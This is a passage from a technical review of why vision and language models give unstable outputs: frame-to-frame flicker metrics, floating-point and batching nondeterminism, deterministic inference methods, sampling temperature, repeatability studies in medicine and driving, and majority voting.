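*G*ᵢ ∩ *G*ⱼ is the set of labelled objects present in both frames. *M*ᵢⱼ contains those that the detector finds in frame *i* but misses in frame *j*, and *M*ⱼᵢ contains those it finds in frame *j* but misses in frame *i*. If two people are in both frames and the detector loses one of them in frame *j*, *C* is (2 − 1 − 0)/2, or 0.5. The score for a video is the average of *C* over all pairs of adjacent frames. For a single object that stays in view throughout, the score equals one minus Zhang and Wang's fragment error at the same thresholds, so the original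 ten-frame track scores 0.44 and the never-detected one scores a perfect 1.

On the videos of the Multiple Object Tracking Challenge, a public test set, consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%. These figures refer to a single step between frames, so even a high percentage can mean frequent switching. At 30 frames a second, each object switches between detected and missed a little less than once a second on average at 97.1% consistency, and about five times a second at 83.2%.

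Neither measure covers false positives. Tung and colleagues count only labelled objects, and Zhang and Wang leave out every box that matches no label. A box that blinks on and off over an empty road therefore affects neither score, although it could make a car brake.

*Worst-frame accuracy* tests whether a model is right throughout a short stretch of video. Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues, in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos and took up to ten frames before and ten after it. Human reviewers removed neighbours that looked different. A classifier then passes only if it labels every remaining frame correctly:

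acc = 1 − (1/*N*) Σᵢ max *L*(*f*(*b*), *y*ᵢ), with the maximum taken over all frames *b* similar to frame *i*

where *f*(*b*) is the predicted label, *y*ᵢ the correct one, and *L* equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Across 47 classifiers, the median drop from ordinary to worst-frame accuracy was 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other. For three detectors, the median drop in average precision was 14 points. The largest version of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, lost only about 6 points, from 95.3% to 89.2% on one of the datasets. All these models date from 2021 or earlier.

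A drop of this kind is a poor measure of how often a model errs, because a set with one wrong frame counts the same as a set with twenty. If a classifier erred independently on 1% of frames, it would get at least one frame wrong in 18% of sets of twenty. A smaller drop also does not always mean a better classifier. When Shankar and colleagues trained a classifier directly on its worst frames, the drop shrank from 15.1 to 6.4 points, but ordinary accuracy fell from 80.8% to 36.2%.

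None of these measures detects changes in a confidence score that don't cross the threshold. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) introduces the *Stability Index*, which compares each labelled object's detections in consecutive frames and includes changes in confidence, position, size and heading. The index requires people to draw labels by hand and link each object's labels across frames.

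### Scores without labels

A vehicle or robot in use has no labels, so several measures use only the detector's output. In *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) assume that real objects move smoothly and do not repeatedly appear and vanish. They link a detector's boxes into tracks, then measure how much of the video consists of tracks shorter than three or ten frames, what share of track frames has no detection, and what share of tracks has any gap. Unlike the labelled measures above, this approach penalises brief false positives.

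One measure of jitter uses a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of positions into slow and fast components. A pedestrian who walks steadily across the image produces mostly slow components, and a bounding box that trembles around her adds fast ones. The jitter error combines the strengths of the components, weighted by frequency, and divides the result by the total length of the tracks. The method cannot distinguish trembling of the box from real movement that is equally fast.

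An object that the detector never finds has no track, so it adds nothing to the continuity error. RetinaNet had higher accuracy than SSD (0.656 against 0.630) but also a higher continuity error (0.943 against 0.862). Chen and colleagues explain that RetinaNet found more of the difficult objects and then lost them from time to time, while SSD probably missed them altogether. An engineer who chose between the two by continuity error alone would therefore pick SSD, the detector that overlooks more objects.

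Processing a detector's output can also lower the error without improving detection. Chen and colleagues filled gaps with predicted boxes, smoothed the positions and withheld every object until its track was more than ten frames long. RetinaNet's continuity error fell from 0.943 to 0.026. The continuity error does not measure whether the predicted boxes were in the right place, or how many real objects went unreported during the wait.

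A newer score has the same weakness. Geng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PTC-IoU*, designed it for roadside cameras that process most frames themselves and send doubtful ones to a stronger detector elsewhere. One of its three parts measures how much of the detector's confidence persists between frames:

Det = *C* / (*S*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − *C*)

*S*ₜ₋₁ and *S*ₜ are the sums of the confidence scores in the previous and current frames. *C* is the sum of the lower score from each pair of matching boxes. Suppose a detector finds two cars with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, then finds only the first, with a score of 0.7. Det is 0.7/(1.7 + 0.7 − 0.7), or 0.41. If the detector had missed the second car in both frames, Det would have been 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. Det would also be 0.41 if the second car had driven out of view, because the formula uses only the detector's output.

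The other two parts check whether each box has one clear match in the previous frame and whether its position fits earlier motion. The full score multiplies the three parts, each raised to a chosen weight. Two consecutive frames with no detections score a perfect 1, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that persistent errors can also score highly.

They also tested whether a low score points to real errors by running the stronger detector on the 30% of frames that the score selected. On roadside video this gave an average precision of 0.680, compared with 0.670 for a random 30% of frames and 0.748 when the stronger detector processed every frame. The result was 0.214 against 0.184 for random selection on aerial video, and 0.313 against 0.290 on pedestrian video. The score therefore finds faulty frames more often than random selection does, but the gain is small.

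Another substitute for labels is agreement between detectors. Rosasco, Volta and colleagues, in *BTQS*, ran four detectors on about 1,800 surveillance videos and treated a person as present whenever at least two of them reported someone. They scored each detector against this consensus with the formula

BTQS = 0.4 · tIoU + 0.4 · sIoU + 0.2 · F1 − 0.5 · *J* − 0.3 · *C*

where tIoU is the overlap in time between a detector's periods of detection and those of the consensus, sIoU is the overlap of the boxes, and F1 is the overall agreement in time. *J* measures how far the starts and ends of the periods differ from the consensus, and *C* is the computing cost relative to the slowest detector.

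YOLO11 ranked first with an average of 0.62 and Faster R-CNN scored 0.50, but Faster R-CNN had the best average on every component except cost. Without the cost term, applying the same weights to the published averages puts Faster R-CNN first with about 0.68 and YOLO11 last with about 0.63, so the original ranking reflects speed more than stability.

A blind spot shared by several detectors also distorts the consensus. If three of them miss a person in a dark doorway, the fourth loses points for finding him. The timing components measure only whether a detector reports anyone at all, so a detector that alternates between two people, as Mask R-CNN did with the man and the woman, would appear perfectly steady on them.

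### Flickering pixels

Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, and their flicker often appears along the edges of objects. *Separable Convolutional LSTMs for Faster Video Segmentation* (Pfeuffer and Dietmayer, 2019) defines two measures. One, *mean flickering pixels*, compares each frame's prediction with a labelled image to map the errors, then counts the differences between the maps of neighbouring frames. It needs a label for every pixel of every frame, which few datasets have.

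Pfeuffer and Dietmayer's alternative, *mean flickering image pixels*, directly compares the model's output in neighbouring frames, so it also counts changes caused by moving objects or a moving camera as flicker. They assume that this extra flicker is about the same for all the models being compared. A model that labels every pixel "road" in every frame gets zero, the best possible score.

The apparent flicker caused by camera motion can be measured if the distance to each point is known. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports that between 15.73% and 29.47% of pixels changed label from one sampled drone image to the next, depending on the model. For one of the models, the researchers used the recorded distances and camera positions to match each pixel with the same point on the ground in the next image. The average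 share of changed labels over five scenes fell from 30.25% to 26.24%, so camera motion accounted for only about an eighth of the apparent flicker in this test.

### Frame rate and annotation noise

The same behaviour can produce different scores at different frame rates. Suppose an emergency light makes a detector lose a car 1.3 times a second, so that the car switches between detected and missed 2.6 times a second. At 10 frames a second, the fragment error is 0.26 and the consistency is 74%. At 30 frames a second, the fragment error is 0.09 and the consistency is 91%, although the detector loses the car just as often and for just as long.

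If fresh noise in each frame instead causes a detector to miss an object in a random 10% of frames, 18% of adjacent pairs differ (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) at any frame rate. Fragment error therefore stays the same when the frame rate goes from 10 to 30 frames per second, but the number of status changes rises from 1.8 to 5.4 a second. Gap lengths in frames are just as ambiguous, since three missed frames last 0.3 seconds at the lower rate and 0.1 at the higher. Gap lengths in seconds and changes per second are easier to compare between cameras, and a report should give the frame rate with them.

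The length of time that a worst-frame accuracy test covers depends on the frame rate. In Shankar and colleagues' test, the ten frames on each side of the chosen frame span about 0.3 seconds. At a third of the frame rate, they would span a full second. The span matters because errors were more common in frames further from the chosen one.

Labelling errors can look like instability in the model. If a person draws one label a pixel further from the reported box than the last, the IoU can fall just below the minimum, which counts as a miss and a status change. Jitter in the labels also raises the centre-position error of a detector whose boxes follow the object exactly. Zhang and Wang's averaging over many IoU minimums makes the change from hit to miss less abrupt, but it does not remove the jitter in the labels.

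Shankar and colleagues measured part of this effect. They corrected the labels of 41% of the chosen frames they kept from one dataset, mostly because visible objects had no label. For one classifier, human review of the labels and of the similarity between frames reduced the measured drop from 16.2 to 14.4 points on one dataset and from 10.0 to 8.9 on the other. Unsuitable frames and labels had therefore inflated the apparent instability by roughly a tenth.

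## Different outputs for the same input: arithmetic, batching and hardware

Every flip described so far followed a change in the input, but a model can also give different outputs for an identical input. This can happen even when random sampling, the deliberate use of chance to pick an answer, is switched off. The differences start with how computers add numbers.

### Why the order of a sum matters

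Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact total is 1012. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 makes 1004, which rounds to 1000. The other two 4s are rounded away in the same way, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 1000, the second gives 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010.

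Real formats are binary and keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, 23 of them for the fraction. BF16, a common format for language models, uses 16 bits, only 7 of them for the fraction, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total of exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

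### How a busy server changes an answer

A company that runs a language model usually processes requests from many users together, in a batch, because its graphics processors (GPUs) work faster that way. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server. For each operation, the GPU runs a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among the processor's cores, and the best division depends on the batch size.

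Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers and a GPU with two cores. If the row is alone in its batch, the kernel gives each core half of it to keep both busy, then adds the two partial sums. If the batch has four rows, each core adds whole rows from left to right. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, a user with the row 1000, 4, 4, 4 would get 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one, even though other users' data never enters the sum.

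Rounding can then enlarge the difference. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, found that most kernels add in FP32 even when the model runs in BF16, and that most of the error arises when a kernel rounds its result to 16 bits for storage. The same number always rounds the same way, so rounding alone does not make two runs differ. But if adding in a different order changes a sum from 1.003906 to 1.003907, BF16 stores the first as 1 and the second as 1.0078.

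At the last layer, the model calculates a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero, which turns off random sampling, it outputs the token with the highest score. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same question diverging at one token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The logarithms of the first two probabilities differ by 0.125, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding step could have closed the gap.

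A language model amplifies such a flip because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Once one run produces "know" and the other "have", their inputs differ. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, processed 350 requests one at a time with Llama-3.1-8B, then again in batches of changing size. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but most outputs had almost no matching stretches after it.

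If rounding changed only one token in a thousand, 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An image classifier gives one label per image. Rounding changes that label only if the image is very close to a decision boundary, and the change does not affect the next image.

### One prompt, 1,000 runs

In September 2025, Horace He measured the effect of batching in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. At temperature zero, he gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

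A repeat of the experiment used batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were identical. The test covers a single prompt, but the drop from 80 different completions to one is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in that system.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much determinism slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42.

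This account contradicts an older explanation, which attributed the differing results to concurrency. GPU cores work at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run. If the GPU adds each partial sum as soon as it arrives, an operation known as atomic addition, the order of addition varies too. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version of this explanation from Yuan and colleagues' paper.

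Atomic addition can make a kernel nondeterministic, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that language models almost never use it when generating text. The models' kernels wait for the partial sums and combine them in a fixed order. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would therefore repeat its outputs. It seems nondeterministic to each user because the other requests in its batches keep changing.

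Later work mostly supports this view. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bitwise identical results for identical inputs when the GPU model, software, number format and division of the model among GPUs were all fixed. It names atomic operations as a rare exception. However, *BlockLock* (2026) reports that its developers had to exclude one attention component and one number format because neither gave repeatable results, so concurrency can still affect results in some software.

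Yuan and colleagues' measurements do not depend on which explanation is right, because they changed the batch size and hardware deliberately.

### Effects on benchmark answers

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On 30 competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning, had a standard deviation across set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Each problem counts for 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is about three problems. On MATH500, a much larger set, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points in BF16.

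The model's text varied far more than its accuracy. On MATH500, over 90% of its answers in BF16 had some difference in wording between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The number of GPUs contributed as well as the batch. Token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, since the GPUs must add together partial results.

Zhu and colleagues tested five models on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, using two types of Nvidia GPU and one from AMD. They compared each answer with the same model's answer in FP32 on an Nvidia H100. In BF16, between 8.0% and 16.5% of answers differed, depending on the model. In FP16, which also has 16 bits but uses 10 of them for the fraction, 3.8% to 6.0% differed. In FP32, at most 0.01% differed, even across GPU types.

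These rates measure disagreement with a more precise calculation, so they do not show how often two BF16 runs would disagree. When the answers differ, either may be correct, and Zhu and colleagues found that greater precision did not systematically change accuracy.

The effect of load alone is smaller. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test on the same hardware and software, sending 8 requests at a time, then 64, then all at once.

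| Model | Problems whose text changed | Problems whose final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

Most of the rewording did not affect the result, and the answers that did change had little net effect on accuracy. However, the answer a user got to a particular question could still depend on the time of day.

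### Deterministic inference and its cost

Developers can reduce the rounding error or fix the order of addition. Reducing the error can slow the model down considerably. For Qwen3-14B on an H100, Zhu and colleagues measured 42 milliseconds per token in BF16 and 547 in FP32, about 13 times as long. On AMD's MI300X, FP32 took 4.4 times as long as BF16. Their method, HEAL, represents a higher-precision number as a pair of 16-bit numbers and took 92 milliseconds per token on the H100. Its answers closely matched the FP32 reference, with 0.06% to 0.10% differing, but it does not guarantee identical bits.

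A fixed order of operations gives identical bits but can prevent a kernel from dividing its work in the fastest way. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, both offer a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version, which builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. Gond and colleagues found that one request for deterministic output can slow down every request in the batch. The throughput of a batch of eleven requests fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415 when one of them required a deterministic answer.

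An alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then recalculates them in groups of fixed size. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last matching token. More than half of requests needed no correction. Only requests that require determinism are checked.

Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone and then fills every later batch up to 256 places with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With few users, most of the computation goes to dummy entries, and with only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places.

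Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order, and the variation comes from the software that switches between them as the batch changes. Detent fixes the choice of kernels before the server starts. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. The best choices depend on the traffic. In one test on long documents, settings tuned for short chats took over four times as long as settings tuned for long documents.

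Large developers have also adopted the approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use, whose overhead the company calls minimal.

CoRun's guarantee does not extend to a different type of GPU, software version or number of GPUs, and Detent's also lapses if the operator changes its settings. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) built kernels that give the same bits however many GPUs share the model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical outputs on three generations of Nvidia GPU, but only for a model's linear layers, which multiply by a matrix of weights.

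### Vision models on different devices and software

A detector that always processes one frame at a time on one computer has a fixed batch size, but its results can still differ between the developer's workstation and the vehicle, or between two versions of the vehicle's software.

Sometimes the difference arises before the model runs. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) tested one image classifier on the same stored photographs on five phones. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed exactly with each other, but their results differed from those shared by the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. The paper traced this to JPEG decoding, which turned identical compressed files into different pixels on the two groups of phones.

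Preparing a model for a device can also change its output. Engineers usually convert a trained model into a plan of operations optimised for the target processor. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) describes a test with TensorFlow Lite, an engine for phones and small computers. Each plan gave identical results on every processor tested, but plans generated on different processors gave different results even when run on the same processor. For the more complex models, no two plans gave the same results. An engineer who rebuilds a model from the same weights may therefore get slightly different outputs.

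Detectors are particularly sensitive because of the processing that follows the network. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) found that detection models agreed less than other vision models when compiled for different engines. Most failures came from operations that an engine only partly supported and from how it ordered results or broke ties. When non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes, a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied boxes remains.

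Switching inference engines can also affect accuracy. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) reports that converting the detector SSD-MobileNet-v1 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite lowered its average precision from 23.1% to 22.3%, and links the loss to differences in how the two engines remove duplicate detections.

### Transient hardware faults

A transient hardware fault is a brief physical error, such as a particle strike that flips one bit in a memory cell. Unlike a rounding error, the change it makes to a number can be small or enormous. In BF16, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives 0.504, an error that will usually vanish in later rounding. Flipping the first bit of the exponent instead gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can corrupt the whole output.

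Neither higher precision nor a fixed order of addition prevents such faults. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits in storage but does not protect calculations in progress. Still, determinism makes faults easier to find. If a system should give identical bits, any mismatch between two runs points to a fault or a software error. DeepSeek's engineers cite this benefit for training. If the mismatch disappears on a further run, the fault was probably transient. If it returns on only one machine, that machine may have a permanent defect.

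### Tests, simulations and replays

A regression test compares the results of a new version of a system with those of the old one. Nondeterminism makes such tests flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed. If each of 200 tests had an independent 1% chance of failing this way, all of them would pass together only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Engineers often respond by rerunning failed tests or allowing larger differences, and either can let a real error through.

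Testing average accuracy avoids most false alarms, but it would miss an update that broke a few dozen answers and fixed as many others.

In a driving simulation, the vehicle's actions affect what its camera records next, so a small difference can grow much as it does in a language model. Suppose the pedestrian's score is 0.5001 in one run and 0.4999 in another, with a threshold of 0.50. The tracker confirms her one frame later in the second run, the car brakes later, and every image after that differs. The two runs could end differently, and an engineer who saw only one would not know how close it had come to the other result.

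Replaying recorded frames avoids this feedback, because the images no longer depend on the car's behaviour. But if a detector missed a pedestrian during the drive and finds her in the replay, the investigator needs to know whether the two calculations were the same. To check this, the investigator needs the pixels that reached the model, not only a compressed video, as well as the compiled model, the software version and the same type of processor. The original scores are also worth recording, because a score of 0.4998 against a threshold of 0.5 would explain the miss even if no replay could reproduce it.

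### Identical inputs and similar inputs

Bitwise determinism guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reversed its answer to a question about butterflies when Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted the image by two pixels, even though they had switched off random sampling. Batch-invariant kernels would have made each answer repeatable, but the two answers would still have differed. Consecutive video frames are never quite identical, so a deterministic detector can flicker as much as any other, and the same flicker will recur every time the video is replayed.

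Determinism can also make fragile answers harder to notice. With ordinary kernels, 8 of the completions began with "New York City", which showed that the model had two continuations with nearly equal scores. A tester who saw only the 1,000 identical completions from the batch-invariant kernels would have missed this. To find such near-ties in a deterministic system, a tester has to examine the scores or make small changes to the input.

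## Random sampling in language and vision-language models

Most services that run language models also add randomness on purpose. With random sampling switched on, each run can produce either of two nearly tied tokens, even if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable.

### From scores to a token

The softmax function turns a model's score *z* for each possible next token into a probability:

*P*(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ / *T*) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ / *T*)

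where *P*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, the sum runs over all tokens *u*, and *T* is the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose a model must advise a caller with one word, and "emergency" scores 3 while "routine" scores 2. The ratio of their probabilities is exp(1/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 the ratio is 2.7, so the model outputs "emergency" in 73% of runs and "routine" in 27%. At *T* = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and the shares are 88% and 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of "emergency" approaches 100%. Engineers also call temperature zero greedy decoding, because the software always takes the top token.

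Software often removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. Neither method would usually remove "routine", which has a probability of 12%.

### How small random choices add up

Random draws add up over a long answer, as rounding differences do, but most change only the wording. They can matter more for an agent, a language model that acts through other software, because each action affects what the agent has to respond to next.

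In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read patient records and order tests, medication and referrals. They ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs, using two small open models at two temperatures.

| | Qwen3-4B at 0.05 | Qwen3-4B at 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
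| Of these, tasks whose orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Of these, tasks with an order in some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Average share of run pairs with different orders | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

Some differences were technical, such as the server address the agent sent an order to. But in 28 of the 43 tasks in the last column, the clinical content differed, for example the dose or the substance to be measured. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score did not capture much of this variation, because in 22 of the 43 tasks all five runs failed even though the agent had placed different orders. The models passed only 18 to 31% of their runs, so these rates are a poor guide to larger models.

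### Measures of agreement between runs

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. If a model gives answer *k* with probability *P*(*k*), the expected value is

*R* = Σₖ *P*(*k*)²

which Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, call self-agreement. If seven of ten runs say "emergency" and three say "routine", 21 + 3 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 53%.

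Many studies instead report the *share of questions answered identically in every run*, or its complement, the flip rate. This share can fall but never rise as runs are added, so a rate from ten runs is not comparable with one from three. Pairwise agreement can be compared across different numbers of runs.

The *entropy* of the answers measures how widely they are spread:

*H* = −Σₖ *P*(*k*) log₂ *P*(*k*)

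Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two answers. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) calculate entropy from the probabilities of each next token, so their measure also reflects uncertainty about wording.

The one-word advice from earlier gives these values:

| Temperature | "Emergency" | Two runs agree | Ten runs all agree | Entropy |
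|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 4% | 0.84 bits |
| 0.5 | 88% | 79% | 28% | 0.53 bits |

For a numeric output, a tester can report the standard deviation across runs or the share of runs within a tolerance. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, the models gave ratings at a temperature of 0.7. For the median model, all repeats were identical on 71% of prompts and within one point of each other on 90%. Rewording or translating the prompt changed the study's results much more than repeating it did.

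Raw agreement can look high because one answer is common. If a model outputs "routine" at random 90% of the time, two runs will agree on 82% of questions. Medical studies therefore often report kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 0 for this model and 1 for perfect agreement.

### Repeated medical and driving questions

In an early test, a University of Toronto team asked ChatGPT the same 150 radiology exam questions three times. AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT does well on board-style exam, but shows poor repeatability* reports agreement across the attempts of 61.3% for GPT-3.5 and 76.7% for GPT-4. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were unreliable, since GPT-4 rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 77% of its wrong answers.

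Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, repeated a telephone triage test on a newer model, GPT-5.2. The model assigned each of 50 short notes about callers to one of five levels of urgency, ten times per note. The level changed at least once for 10 notes (20%). The model was right in all ten runs for 28 notes and wrong in all ten for 12. These 12 were not among the 10 notes whose level changed, so each must have received the same wrong level every time. They produced 120 of the model's roughly 171 wrong answers, so comparing runs would have missed about 70% of the errors. In single runs on the same notes, most of the model's errors sent callers to more urgent care than they needed. Letting the model search the web raised its accuracy from 66% to 71%, but also raised the share of notes whose level changed to 26%.

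Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems twice in July 2026. Physicians judged that both answers would lead a patient to do the same thing for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. For two, five and eight questions respectively, the advice moved by at least two of five urgency levels or switched between emergency care and routine or home care. The researchers used the public websites and left about ten days between rounds, so a change to the service may have caused some of these differences. In a smaller test with 30 pairs of answers per chatbot, *Large language models for late-life depression* found such large changes in urgency in one pair for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and four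 for Doubao.

Vision-language models show similar variation. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy differed by 7 percentage points between the best and worst of five identical runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its label for between 16.3% and 37.2% of 43 video clips across repeated runs, depending on the set-up. According to the paper, reasoning models sample an internal chain of reasoning before they answer, so the label can vary even at a temperature of zero.

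Chang and colleagues tested models on questions about driving scenes but shuffled the answer options between rounds, so the inputs were not identical. GPT-4o answered 76.2% of the questions correctly in a single round, but the share it answered correctly every time was 66.1%. The corresponding figures were 79.1% and 69.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 55.1% and 33.8% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. The drop reflects both random sampling and sensitivity to the order of the options.

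A more stable model is not necessarily a better one. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Llama-3-8B, a small and older model, gave the same recommendation in all three runs for all 60 cases, while GPT-5 did so for 95% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 90%. Shyr and colleagues ran each of 608 diagnostic cases 100 times for every combination of three models and five prompts, and found no correlation between repeatability and diagnostic accuracy.

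### Voting over sampled answers

A common way to reduce the variation is self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and returning the most frequent one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early example in which voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM-540B, an older Google model.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the software draws five independent samples. The chance that exactly *m* are correct is

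C(5, *m*) *p*ᵐ (1 − *p*)⁵⁻ᵐ

where *p* is the chance that one sample is correct and C(5, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* of the five.

| Correct samples | Result of vote | *p* = 60% | *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| 4 | right | 25.9% | 7.7% |
| 3 | right | 34.6% | 23.0% |
| 2 | wrong | 23.0% | 34.6% |
| 1 | wrong | 7.7% | 25.9% |
| 0 | wrong | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| **Vote is right** | | **68.3%** | **31.7%** |

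The vote raises accuracy from 60% to 68.3% in one case and lowers it from 40% to 31.7% in the other. With 25 samples the figures would be about 85% and 15%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a proof of Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that the majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as their number grows if each is right more than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) gives an upper limit of exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²) on the chance of a wrong majority among *n* samples when *p*, the chance that each sample is right, is above one half. It also notes that the same limit applies to the chance of a right majority when *p* is below one half.

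If a model answered half the questions on a test correctly 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, its average accuracy would be 50% with or without the vote. Repeated votes would still agree with each other more often than single answers do, so the system would look more reliable. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) also found that, in real models, more votes raised accuracy on easy questions and lowered it on difficult ones.

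With more than two options, the correct answer can win a vote with less than half the samples if the wrong answers are scattered. If the correct answer has a 40% chance and three wrong answers have 20% each, a vote over five samples is right 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. The benefit of voting therefore depends on how often a model repeats the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers matched on a set of mathematics problems rose from 38% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% in the 32-billion one. It also rose on the other four benchmarks. However, reasoning cut the share of problems that the models got wrong more often than not by a factor of 2.7 on average, and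 the two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall benefit of voting.

Voting can make a correct answer less likely on most questions in a hard set, even as it raises average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger. Both are small models without a reasoning mode.

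The size of the majority carries some information. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ)

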